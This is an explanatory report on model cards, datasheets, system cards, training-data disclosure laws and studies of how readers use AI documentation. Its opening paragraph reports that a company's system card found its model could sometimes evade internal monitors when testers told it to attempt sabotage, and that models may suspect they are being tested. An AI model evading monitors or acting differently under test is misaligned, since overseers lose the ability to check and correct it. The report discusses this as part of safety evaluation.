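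A company can also use a model card to publish bad news about its own product. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and that the model could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers told it to attempt sabotage. It also warns that observing no failures does not prove the model reliable, partly because models can suspect they are being tested. Such admissions make the card more credible than one with only good results, but the company still decides what to include.

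Training data get much less space. OpenAI gives them one sentence in the GPT-6 Astra card, saying that it used diverse datasets and filtered them, partly to reduce personal information. The 2025 cards from Anthropic and Google listed broad types of source, such as public web pages, but not how much data came from each. Readers couldn't answer even a few of the datasheet questions from descriptions like these.

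OpenAI discloses more when the law requires it. *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a form that OpenAI had to publish under EU law, lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word), more than a billion images and more than a million hours each of audio and video. OpenAI collected web pages from about March 2013 to May 2026, may have used ChatGPT conversations depending on users' settings, and generated some data with three of its earlier models. The form is still vague where copyright holders and researchers would most want detail. The only dataset OpenAI names is Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages. Asked for the most relevant websites, it lists only types of site, such as academic repositories and government resources.

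System cards also change after publication. Nineteen days after releasing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, because it had set up the original test incorrectly. It recorded the correction in a change log, which is good practice. But a hospital comparing products from a saved copy of the first version would have used the wrong scores, and could not have noticed the error from that copy alone.

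The order of contents also varies. In the GPT-6 Astra card, the assessment of the most severe risks, including biological weapons and cyberattacks, starts on page 71. In OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, it comes near the beginning. Mowshowitz (2026) skips much of that card in a detailed commentary, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, on the grounds that many results look exactly as one would expect. Skipping results this way takes experience with these documents, and a first-time buyer has no way to tell which results are routine.

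### A card that helps deployers decide

A much narrower model has a card closer to the original idea. In November 2026, OpenAI (2026) released an image classifier for detecting child sexual abuse material, with a model card. Many online platforms already compare uploads with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, but this cannot find new ones. A classifier estimates how likely a previously unidentified image is to show abuse. Outsiders can hardly test such a tool, because possessing the images is a crime in most countries. OpenAI trained and tested its classifier with help from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US organization that receives reports of such material.

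Margaret Mitchell, who led the original model-card proposal, is one of five people who assessed the new card. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, draw attention to the separate results by race. The classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups. An overall detection rate would have hidden this gap, just as the 95% figure hid the results for rural patients.

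Rodriguez and colleagues caution that the gap will appear in practice only if the test images resemble real ones, and that US racial categories are a poor measure of how people look. The card also includes results by age and sex. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), performance is weaker on images of the youngest children, and OpenAI states that it has not tested the classifier on video. ROOST makes free safety software and worked with OpenAI to connect the classifier to it. One of its leaders co-wrote the assessment with Mitchell, so the praise is not entirely from outsiders, although the figures highlighted in the assessment are unflattering to OpenAI.

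Rodriguez and colleagues argue that a platform can use this information to decide where to set the detection threshold and when to bring in human reviewers. Lowering the threshold would catch more of the images the classifier now misses, including those of Black children, but also cause more false alarms. A platform that hosts mainly video knows it has to run its own tests first. A platform that finds the gap unacceptable can press OpenAI to reduce it and measure progress against the published figure.

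The platform cannot find out whether a competing product is better, because the other developers publish no cards. OpenAI therefore risks criticism for a gap that its competitors may share. In an earlier article in Tech Policy Press, Mitchell and others argued that competition had made model cards normal in general machine learning, where developers choosing among hundreds of models reward those with good documentation. Child safety tools come from very few suppliers, who have never faced that pressure. ROOST describes the result as a "tragedy of first movers", in which everyone would benefit from openness but nobody wants to start.

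### Why the base rate matters

Even a model card that reports very low error rates leaves out the base rate, which is how common the thing being detected is among the cases the model will see. Only the deployer can supply this number, and it greatly affects what share of the model's alarms are correct.

Suppose a platform receives a million images, of which 100 show abuse. Its classifier flags 90% of the abuse images and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It therefore flags 90 images that show abuse and about 1,000 that don't, so about 8% of the flagged images show abuse. Researchers call this share the *precision*, and the share of abuse images that the classifier flags the *recall*.

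The next table keeps the same classifier and changes only the base rate.

| True cases per million images | True cases flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |
| 500,000 | 450,000 | 500 | 99.9% |

Developers need plenty of true cases to measure recall, so they often test on data like the bottom row, with about as many true cases as innocent ones. A developer could truthfully report 99.9% precision from such a test, but on a platform in the top row, 92% of the alarms would be false. OpenAI's card has a section on this problem, and ROOST singles out that section as the kind of disclosure organizations need.

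If each flagged image takes a minute to review, the platform in the top row needs about 18 hours of review for every million uploads. If it closed accounts automatically, it would make about 11 wrongful closures for each correct one. To make half its alarms correct without losing any detections, it would need to cut the false alarm rate from one in 1,000 innocent images to about one in 11,000.

OpenAI also estimated how the classifier would perform on images its users upload. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that the company expects 48% fewer flags than from its existing tool while finding about the same number of abuse images. Each flag would then be about twice as likely to be right. In the example above, the number of flagged images would fall from 1,090 to 567, and precision would rise from 8% to 16%.

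Early users of the classifier reported other figures. Reviewers at fal, a company that hosts image-generating models, confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags. At invideo AI, which makes video software, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations. These results shouldn't be ranked, because fal's figure is the precision of only the most confident flags, invideo AI's also depends on the company's rules for banning people, and SafetyKit's is recall on one kind of image. New users should expect their own figures to differ from these.

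### What a score leaves out

A classifier gives the same kind of answer each time, which makes it relatively easy to test. Language models write free text, so their scores depend on many more choices by the tester, mainly the exact wording of the prompts and settings such as how much randomness the model may use, but also how to grade the answers. Model cards often report only a percentage and the name of a benchmark, a standard set of test questions.

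Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, show how far the prompts alone can change a result. They tested one small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by asking it to write about Christian and Muslim men and women in four occupations. They varied the wording and the random settings, and counted how often the answers contained words linked to stereotypes. When they asked the model to continue a story, the rate was above 5% for all four groups. When they asked for a memo from a human resources department, it was below 5% for all four. An auditor using a 5% limit could honestly have passed or failed the model, depending on the prompt. The study covers one small model and uses a simple keyword count, but it shows that readers can learn very little from a bias score on a model card unless the card also includes the prompts.

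Fairness tests can also miss differences between groups when they leave out refusals. Suppose a chatbot answers 95 of 100 requests from one group of users and 70 of 100 from another, and its answers are equally good for both. A tester who leaves out the refusals would find no difference between the groups. Vladimirova and colleagues say many testers do this, and they propose Fairness Cards, in which developers would have to report the prompts, the grading method and how they treated refusals.

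The version of the system matters just as much. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, tested several variants of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, all with the same underlying model but different safeguards (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). One early variant, with the external filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help evading the screening meant to stop people obtaining dangerous biological material. After SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, the company supplied an updated variant that refused every time. The variants with full safeguards had refused from the start. A refusal rate for "GPT-6.2 Astra" could therefore have been close to zero or 100%, depending on which variant was tested and when.

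In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) try to supply the missing context for scores that are already public. Their software combines existing records of test results with descriptions of the benchmarks and models, so developers don't have to fill in another form. They have applied it to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models.

Reuel and colleagues start by working out what each score refers to. A reader might see that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. They trace this score to a collection of results by the testing company Artificial Analysis, and identify it as accuracy on the advanced problems in MATH-500, a version of the benchmark. Another company's "MATH" score might cover different problems or use a different grading rule, which would make comparing the two meaningless.

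The software then adds four kinds of information to a score. It flags missing settings that someone would need to repeat the test, a problem that affects 96.5% of the results when grouped by model, benchmark and measure. It shows how much of the recommended documentation exists, and whether the developer or an outsider reported the result. It also compares scores from different sources and points out differences in how they ran the test. When more than one organization reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in about half of cases. The software has one display for researchers and another for policy readers, who may need the warnings more than the technical settings.

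This approach doesn't require more work from developers, but it can only collect what someone has published. If a developer never recorded the prompts, the software can only show a blank. A language model writes many of the benchmark descriptions from published sources. The system checks them for consistency, but a mistake in the original paper could still end up in the card.

A complete model card can describe a weak test, and readers could easily mistake its completeness for rigor. The maker of the hospital tool could test it only on city patients and still get a perfect score for completeness by publishing every setting, the exact software version and a careful estimate of uncertainty.

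## How much do developers disclose, by choice and under law?

Few developers write a complete model card. Hugging Face encourages but does not require people who share models on its site to write model cards, so the site is a good place to see what developers disclose by choice.

### Voluntary model cards

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined the 74,970 models on Hugging Face in October 2022. Only 43% had a card, but those models received 90.5% of all downloads. The team used software to search the 32,111 cards for keywords that belong to each section, such as "CO2" for environmental impact.

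| Section | Share of all cards | Share of cards for the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

The software looked for keywords, so it counted a section with one vague sentence as filled in. Many sections were thin. Liang and colleagues sorted the sentences by theme and found test results in only 26.9% of the evaluation sections, or about 4% of all cards. Developers who reported results tended to give averages over a whole test set, so separate results for different groups of people, the core of the original model-card proposal, must have been very rare.

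The figure for training also overstates how much developers disclose. Only 32.7% of the training sections described the training data, while 39.5% described settings, such as how many examples the model processed at a time. The share of cards with a training section was rising, while the shares with limitations and evaluation sections were falling.

Popular models had longer cards, which could mean that good cards attract users or that well-funded teams produce both good models and good cards. To find out, Liang and colleagues picked 42 models from the site's 5,000 most downloaded, each with no card or one of at most 100 words. A Hugging Face employee, also an author of the study, wrote a detailed card for each model. The new cards averaged about 600 words and took about 40 minutes each. The team compared these models' downloads in the three weeks before and after adding the cards with those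 of 92 similar models whose cards they left unchanged.

Liang and colleagues uploaded the cards in two batches. Weekly downloads rose by 29% in the batch of 16 models, with a 95% interval from about 11% to 48%. In the batch of 26, they rose by 2.2%, slightly less than the 2.4% rise among the comparison models. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the larger batch. But the uploads were only a week apart, so the three weeks after each one included the holiday, which should also have affected the comparison models. A new card may increase downloads of some models, but 42 models are too few to be sure. Download counts also can't show whether people read the cards or chose more suitable models because of them.

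### A newer count and its zeros

Hugging Face users created about 100,000 models in 2022 and more than 1.1 million in 2025, according to Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*. For each of the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads, they used a free tool to produce an AI bill of materials, a file that lists a model's components, data, license and known limits in standard fields that other software can read. The tool also scored each file for completeness, and the average was 54 out of 100.

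Seven of the model-card fields are empty in every file, including intended use, ethical considerations, performance measures and information about training. This is probably because the tool doesn't extract the information or doesn't put it in those fields. It is unlikely that every developer left it out, since Liang and colleagues found training sections in about three-quarters of cards and quoted developers' descriptions of intended uses. Erfan and colleagues concede that the tool's limitations may affect which fields appear. They checked 100 files against the tool's own score reports, but that check could not detect text on the cards that the tool had missed.

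The tool can also make documentation look better than it is. Every file gets 20 of the 100 points for basic fields, such as the file's format and serial number, that contain no information about the model. Nearly every file also has a description of the model, but Erfan and colleagues found that only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions were more than placeholder text.

The results between these extremes are more believable, though they also depend on the tool. It found a license for 73% of the models, a named dataset for 39%, technical limitations for 17% and an assessment of safety risks for 10%. The figure for limitations is almost the same as in 2022, but the two studies used different methods and sets of models, so this doesn't prove that nothing changed. Models that are well documented in one respect also tend to be well documented in others. Among models with both a named dataset and a link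 to a research paper, 49% listed technical limitations, compared with 7% of models with neither.

### How open the largest companies are

Many of the most widely used models, including the latest ones behind ChatGPT, cannot be downloaded from Hugging Face. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers have published since 2023, scores the companies that make such models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) uses 100 indicators, each with a definition, notes on what counts as enough detail and an example of a good answer. Thirty-four cover what goes into a model, such as data, labor and computing power; 30 cover the model and its release; and 36 cover how people use it and the effects of that use. For example, one indicator covers the developer's five largest sources of licensed data, and another covers whether the developer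 runs a public reward program for people who report flaws.

Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of the 13 submitted reports on their own practices. For the other six, the team collected the information itself, using AI agents to help search and reviewing everything the agents found. Companies could then clarify their practices and disclose more.

The average score on the index was just under 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses did best. Companies that let anyone download their models were not always open about how they made them. Among these companies, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30.

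The average had been 58 in 2024, but the fall doesn't cleanly measure how much more secretive companies became, because Wan and colleagues substantially changed the indicators. Some now require more specific answers. In 2025 a company had to list the capabilities it had deliberately trained for, while in earlier editions it could get credit for describing several of its model's capabilities. The 2025 index also added a group of questions about monitoring after release, and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The rise from 37 to 58 between 2023 and 2024 was also largely due to a change of method, because companies wrote reports for the index for the first time and made new information public on about 17 indicators each.

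Some of the fall in scores came from companies disclosing less. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its computing power, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. The size of the fall also varied under the same new indicators. Amazon lost 2 points, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. The scores partly reflect how much effort a company puts into the index, since companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher. A high score doesn't mean that a model is safe or that the company's statements are true.

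Large companies usually publish tests of their models' abilities and risks, though often without enough detail for anyone to repeat them, and disclose little about training data and computing power. Developers on Hugging Face do nearly the opposite, describing training most often and usually leaving out evaluation. Some of these developers may never have run a test, but a company that paid for licensed data knows what it bought and is choosing not to disclose it.

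Secrecy about training data also makes published test results less informative. If some test questions were in the training data, a model may score well by reproducing memorized answers. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training and test data overlapped.

### What the law requires

Legislators have begun to require developers to provide some of the missing information. The main rules apply to different companies and require different facts, and some of the resulting documents never become public.

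| Rule | Who must disclose | What they must disclose | Who can read it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI available to Californians | A summary of training data on twelve topics | Anyone | In force since January 2026, under challenge in court |
| EU AI Act, public summary | Developers of general-purpose models | A summary of training content | Anyone | Enforcement began in August 2026 |
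| EU AI Act, technical documentation | Developers of general-purpose models, with an exception for many open-source ones | How they designed, trained and tested the model | Regulators on request; companies building on the model get a separate set of information | Enforcement began in August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | A transparency report on each new model | Anyone, apart from redacted passages | In force since January 2026 |
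| US "source attributes" rule | Makers of certified health records software | 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply | Users of the software | Ends on December 28, 2026 |

AB 2013 covers generative systems released since January 2022, including free ones. A developer must post a new summary whenever it substantially modifies a system. "Training" includes testing and fine-tuning, as the statute's text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* makes clear. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, lists the topics a developer must address:

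1. The sources or owners of the datasets
2. How the data serve the system's purpose
3. How many data points there are, for which ranges and estimates are acceptable
4. What kinds of data they are
5. Whether they include material under copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain
6. Whether the developer bought or licensed them
7. Whether they include personal information
8. Whether they include aggregate information about consumers
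9. Whether and why the developer cleaned or processed them
10. When the developer collected them, and whether collection continues
11. When the developer first used them
12. Whether the developer used synthetic data, which software generates

A datasheet covers many of these topics too, but in far more detail for each dataset. AB 2013 requires only a "high-level summary," a phrase it doesn't define. An earlier draft required a description of each dataset. According to the law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup, legislators weakened this requirement because they recognized that a company's choice of data might itself be a trade secret. The law has no penalties of its own, so the state's attorney general would probably have to enforce it through California's general law against unfair competition.

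The EU's AI Act requires developers to disclose different information to different readers. Copyright holders and the public get the summary of training content. Regulators can ask for technical documentation on matters such as the model's design, training process, test results and energy use. Developers must also give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do. An outsider who reads only the public summary therefore sees a small part of what the developer must document.

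SB 53 comes closer to requiring a system card, and developers can comply by publishing one. For models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the law requires a transparency report with basic facts such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risks and state how far outside evaluators were involved. The report does not have to cover training data or results for different groups of people. Companies may redact trade secrets, which *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) says makes such laws easier to defend in court.

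The US health rule is the most specific of these. Its 31 source attributes include who funded the tool, which patients it is for, which uses to avoid, whether race or age is an input, how well the training data represent the intended patients, and measures of validity and fairness. They cover most of what a hospital committee would ask. But makers could mark some items as unavailable, including whether anyone had validated the tool on outside data, one of the facts the committee most needs. After December 28, hospitals that want any of these facts will have to ask for them in their contracts.

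### What companies have published

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* shows how little detail a high-level summary can contain. OpenAI lists its sources as publicly available data, data from partners, information that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate, and synthetic data. It gives the amount as "trillions of tokens." It posted a single statement for its systems in general, so readers can't learn how the data differ between models. A novelist also can't learn from it whether OpenAI trained on a particular book.

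Smaller companies have also kept to generalities. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) looks more thorough because it covers the topics one by one, but it describes the company's sources as "publicly accessible, licensed, and proprietary datasets." It explains how the data serve the system's purpose by saying that they further the company's mission to unite emotional and raw intelligence, which could describe almost any collection of text.

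According to the law firm Goodwin (2026), many developers had been waiting to see what the leading companies would post and are likely to copy their approach. The first few statements may therefore do more to define "high-level summary" than the statute does, unless a court or the attorney general sets a stricter standard. Ervin Cohen & Jessup doubt that one collective summary is enough. For example, the first topic is the sources or owners of the datasets, and readers learn little from a list of sources if they can't see who supplied which dataset.

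OpenAI has disclosed more in Europe, where it fills in a form for a particular model, as it did for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated July 29, four days before enforcement began. Developers seem to disclose more in response to specific questions and a regulator that can fine them than in response to an open-ended request, though one company's documents are limited evidence for this. But OpenAI states that the disclosures for each of these models apply to all later releases in the model's lifecycle, so readers can't tell what changed between releases.

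### The case for secrecy

Developers have serious reasons to withhold details about training data. Finding good data takes a lot of time and money, and a competitor that learned what a company had chosen could copy it without paying to test alternatives. xAI, the maker of Grok, told a court that requiring disclosure would "gut the AI industry" (Bloomberg Law, *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing*, 2026). It later argued that even a partial account of its sources could tip off rivals. California's legislators accepted a milder version of this concern when they weakened the wording of AB 2013.

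The risk of lawsuits is another reason companies disclose little about their training data. Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion, and a detailed public list of training data could help other authors and publishers prepare claims. That risk is a poor argument against disclosure, because many copyright holders want the lists so they can find out whether a company used their work.

Neither reason justifies every gap. A company can report error rates by group, or how much of a test was in the training data, without naming its suppliers. IBM scored 95, so a company can be open about nearly everything the index covers and stay in business. But IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which may value this openness more than ChatGPT's users do, so the same disclosure could still hurt OpenAI or xAI.

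xAI, which now calls itself SpaceXAI, has sued to overturn AB 2013 on two main grounds. It argues that its knowledge of which data to use is property, and that making it publish this knowledge amounts to taking property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids. It also argues that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling it to speak. The company has meanwhile posted a summary of its own, which names only broad groups of data.

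xAI's property claim depends on how much detail the law requires. Sokhansanj points out that OpenAI and Anthropic posted their statements without apparent difficulty. If California accepts statements as general as theirs, xAI will struggle to show that complying would reveal anything valuable. Its best argument is that the law also covers models released before it was passed, when developers had more reason to expect their data to stay secret.

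The free-speech dispute is over how closely a court should examine the law. US courts generally allow governments to require businesses to disclose plain facts about their products, and California argues that training-data summaries are such facts and help consumers choose between systems. xAI wants the court to apply the strictest test, which would require the state to show that the law is closely fitted to a compelling interest. According to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026), xAI argues in a brief that the only interest California had offered was consumers' curiosity, and that this is not enough.

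The vague statements make it harder for xAI to show that it would lose a secret, but they also make it harder for California to show that consumers benefit. Someone choosing between ChatGPT and Grok would learn little from reading that both companies train on public, third-party and user data.

In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), the judge found that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. The company appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which heard arguments on November 18. One judge there asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. Popular AI reports that the court had not published a decision by November 28, and the law remains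 in force.

The appeal is only about whether to suspend the law for now, but Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling for xAI could undermine other transparency laws. Sokhansanj says SB 53 is among the laws at risk, and that the court's reasoning could also extend to disclosure rules in finance, health and environmental protection. A narrow ruling would do less damage, since SB 53 already allows companies to redact trade secrets.

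### Contents without reasons

*What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) argues that even a complete list of training data would leave out much of what people need to hold a company to account. A list shows what the company included but not why, and readers can't challenge a decision they don't know was made. Orr adds that people build datasets through improvised choices and repeated revisions, which the documentation later presents as a tidy sequence of steps. Miceli and colleagues' study of image labeling supports this.

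Orr's example is the crawler, the software that companies use to collect web pages. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each run their own. The public doesn't know how these crawlers find new pages or decide which to collect first, and earlier research on crawlers suggests that these choices can favor older, well-linked, English-language pages from institutions. A company could truthfully report that it trained on "the public web" even if its crawler skipped most pages in a small language. A list of sites might reveal the imbalance but not its cause, which could be a deliberate choice, a limit on cost or a default setting that nobody had examined.

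Orr also criticizes the existing statements as vague, using OpenAI's as the main example. Vagueness is a separate problem that stricter rules could fix. Nobody has yet seen what people could do with a detailed public list of a leading company's training data. A photographer looking for stolen pictures mostly needs to know what is in the data, and people could find the copyright notices in BookCorpus from the files alone. The reasons behind a dataset matter more to a regulator deciding whether a company was careless, or to a community that wants the next dataset to treat it differently.

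### Letting software write the card

Many of the gaps on Hugging Face probably exist because writing cards takes time. Software could do some of the writing, and simple tools already do. Of the 32,111 cards that Liang and colleagues examined, 639 had an environmental section, and 542 of those sections appear to come from programs that write part of a model's card as they train it.

A language model can draft much more of a card if it has access to the project's files. It can take the model's size and structure from a configuration file, and the settings and dataset names from the training code. A license file, a log of test scores or a research paper would let it fill in further sections. The Hugging Face employee who wrote the 42 cards spent about 40 minutes on each. A language model could produce a draft in a minute or two, though someone would still have to check it. Wan and colleagues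 found that AI agents made their search for companies' disclosures more effective but could not fully replace the people doing it.

Software cannot report a fact that nobody recorded. A language model drafting a card for the hospital's sepsis tool may find in the source code that the developer used billing codes to decide which past patients had sepsis, but not that a doctor on the team objected. If nobody tested the tool on rural patients, the language model will have no result to report. Teams that plan their work in writing, or give it to AI agents that keep logs, record more of their reasons for a language model to collect, though someone who was involved would have to confirm which reasons determined the team's decisions.

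The section on intended use is also different, because it is partly a promise. A language model given training records that are all from adults can suggest that the sepsis tool is unsuitable for children. The company still has to decide whether to rule out that use, and answer for its decision if a hospital ignores the warning.

Automatic writing could also make documentation less honest. The placeholder descriptions in Erfan and colleagues' files pass the tool's check for a description, but a person can see at once that they are empty. A language model could fill the same space with fluent, plausible sentences about bias and limitations that would suit almost any model. Readers would then lose the blank or plain "we don't know" that shows them which questions to ask. It would be safer for the software to name the file behind each entry and leave the remaining questions to the makers. This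 would also partly answer Gebru and colleagues' objection to automation, since the makers would still have to think about the questions that require judgment.

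## Do readers understand and use the documents?

A document improves a decision only if someone opens it, understands it, decides differently because of it, and is right to do so. A hospital committee might open the sepsis tool's model card, learn that the developer tested the tool only on adults, and keep it off the children's ward. That is a better decision if the tool does badly on children, but if it works well, the ward loses a useful warning. Studies of readers tend to measure only one or two of these four steps, and success at one doesn't guarantee success at the next. The download experiment by Liang and colleagues measured none of them directly, since people can download a model without opening its card.

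### Engineers with a flawed dataset

Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, asked 23 machine-learning engineers, eight of them students, to plan a face-recognition project for a fictional chain of jewelry stores that wanted to identify repeat offenders and suspicious behavior. Everyone received a description of the project and 171 photographs, chosen so that about 89% seemed to show white people and 71% men. Eleven of the engineers, chosen at random, also received a datasheet. According to the datasheet, the photographs came from a website whose users were mostly white and male, and the people in them might not have consented to publication.

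The engineers thought aloud for about 25 minutes as they worked. Boyd then interviewed them, starting with neutral questions about their plans and ending with a direct question about ethical or legal issues.

Ten of the 11 engineers given a datasheet opened it without encouragement. Three of them remarked on its length and set it aside, but returned to it when they had questions about the data. Seven of the 11 raised an ethical issue while working, compared with four of the 12 engineers without a datasheet. The groups were small, and if datasheets made no difference, a gap at least this large in their favor would still appear by chance about 15% of the time. Boyd describes the datasheet group as raising issues earlier and more often, but "earlier" means during the task instead of in the interview. Boyd doesn't compare how many minutes people took to notice a problem, because it was often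 unclear when they had first noticed it.

People's comments as they read are more persuasive than the counts. Four of the seven first raised an issue while looking at the datasheet, some of them at a technical passage about how the makers had selected the photographs. One engineer skimmed much of the datasheet, joking about not caring, then reached the answer that nobody had analyzed the effects on the people pictured and said, "Now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable." Another took the datasheet's existence as a sign that someone had already discussed the concerns, but went on to read it critically.

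It is unclear whether noticing a problem led to different decisions. All four engineers who proposed replacing the dataset had a datasheet, but too few people offered a decision before the interview for Boyd to compare the groups. One engineer without a datasheet considered stopping the project altogether.

The engineers also disagreed about what a better dataset would look like. Some wanted the faces to match the stores' customers, while others wanted equal numbers from each group. One planned to darken photographs of light-skinned people. Another considered doing this but rejected it because facial features differ as well as skin color. A researcher would have to judge these plans before counting how many people had made better decisions.

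Asking engineers about ethics would take much less work and might achieve some of the same effect. By the end of the interview, 22 of the 23 engineers had named at least one ethical issue, and the exception was the one who had a datasheet and never opened it. Boyd suggests asking only from time to time, because engineers who are asked at every meeting might start to answer "no" out of habit. The sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests after the killing of George Floyd, so many participants may already have been thinking about race and policing.

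### What non-experts make of a model card

Engineers are the easiest readers to satisfy because the documents use their vocabulary. In *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) first showed several designs to ten experts in machine learning, language technology and AI ethics. All ten doubted that a non-expert would understand a model card or know how to act on it. The team then recruited 20 analysts who used such models at work but had no university training in machine learning, statistics or computer science.

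Each analyst explored a real Hugging Face card for a model that labels text as positive or negative. Almost half could not correctly say what the model did. Four thought it was some general kind of text classifier, and one mistook a dataset for the model. Three of those who answered correctly were not confident in their answer.

The analysts had trouble partly because the developers had adapted the model from another one, so the information was split between two cards. One analyst took "bias" to mean overfitting, a fault in which a model follows its training examples too closely, and did not connect the word with discrimination. Another agreed that unintended uses were important but asked how anyone was supposed to know what they were. A third expected to lose patience after 30 or 40 seconds.

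The analysts then tried an interactive card for the same model. It gave the essentials in a short list and hid the technical details until the reader asked for them. It defined terms and warned when a group was too small for a reliable score. Analysts could type in their own sentences, dispute the model's answers and see how the results changed. Eighteen of the 20 found this card easier to read and understand. Fifteen said adding examples helped them, and 13 mentioned the layout. Several of the improvements, such as definitions and warnings, don't require interactivity, so a developer could add them to an ordinary card.

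The comparison probably favours the interactive card. Everyone saw the standard card first and then watched a demonstration of the interactive one, so they already knew something about the model before they used the interactive card themselves. Fifteen analysts said they would use such a card in their daily work, but Crisan and colleagues did not test whether it led anyone to choose a more suitable model. The interactive card also did little to help with ethics. Only four analysts said that its ethically difficult sample sentences could stimulate discussion, and two worried that more guidance would give people a false sense of security.

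Trained readers can also understand each fact in a document but struggle to use the facts together. In *Having Confidence in My Confidence Intervals*, Triedman, Sarathy and colleagues (2025) gave documentation for two sets of Wikipedia page-view counts to 15 people experienced in data science. To protect Wikipedia readers' privacy, the publisher had rounded the counts in one set and added calibrated random noise to those in the other. Participants readily used simple figures for the size of the error but struggled to work out the uncertainty when they combined several counts.

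In the rounded set, the publisher rounds each count up to the next 100, so a single count is at most 99 too high. But a total of 30 daily counts is about 1,500 too high on average, because every error is in the same direction. A sentence about totals in the documentation would help more than a longer explanation of rounding. Because the set with random noise was more useful, several participants also wrongly assumed that it protected privacy less.

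### What writers give readers to work with

The engineers in the jewelry-store experiment read a careful datasheet that a researcher had prepared for them. *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, by Heger, Marquis and colleagues, suggests that readers at work may get much less detailed ones. Its 14 participants, from four teams at one large technology company, answered the full list of datasheet questions about a dataset they had recently used.

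Only one of the 11 datasheets the team analyzed was consistently detailed. Many answers were a single line or just "Yes", and participants who didn't know an answer usually left it blank or wrote that they were unsure. Only one participant asked a colleague to confirm an answer. Five answered the question about unsuitable uses with some version of "no", and others mentioned only uses that policies or regulations prohibited. Most focused on whether they had permission to use the data and did not connect the questions with possible harm until the interviewers prompted them.

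Participants also wrote largely for themselves and didn't explain terms an outsider wouldn't know. Most saw documentation as useful, for example to introduce new colleagues to a dataset, but one said, "Nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork." The same participant said that most people glance at the team's wiki page and then arrange a meeting to ask questions, so even a thorough page may get little attention.

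Heger and colleagues stress that their study does not evaluate datasheets. They gave participants a 15-page form without adapting it to their work, whereas Gebru and colleagues want dataset makers to adapt the questions. Ten of the 14 participants also chose datasets that keep growing, which many of the questions don't fit well. The results are better evidence of what happens when a company adds a form to people's work without giving them time or a reason to fill it in well than of how useful datasheets are.

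Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, tried to improve model documentation with software. They first checked 132 documents about models, most of which their makers called model cards. About a third described uses to avoid, and 35% had some discussion of ethics or bias. The team then built DocML, an add-on for the notebooks in which data scientists write and run code. It displays the sections of a model card beside the code, explains what belongs in each and links to good examples. It also warns authors about empty sections before they export the card.

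Sixteen people who had previously shared a model took part in the test, half of them using DocML. Everyone received an incomplete model card that contradicted the code in three places. They had about 20 minutes to choose a model and improve its card, and another 20 to develop and document a new model. Three of the eight DocML users added ethical considerations, such as the model's use of race, and none of the other eight did.

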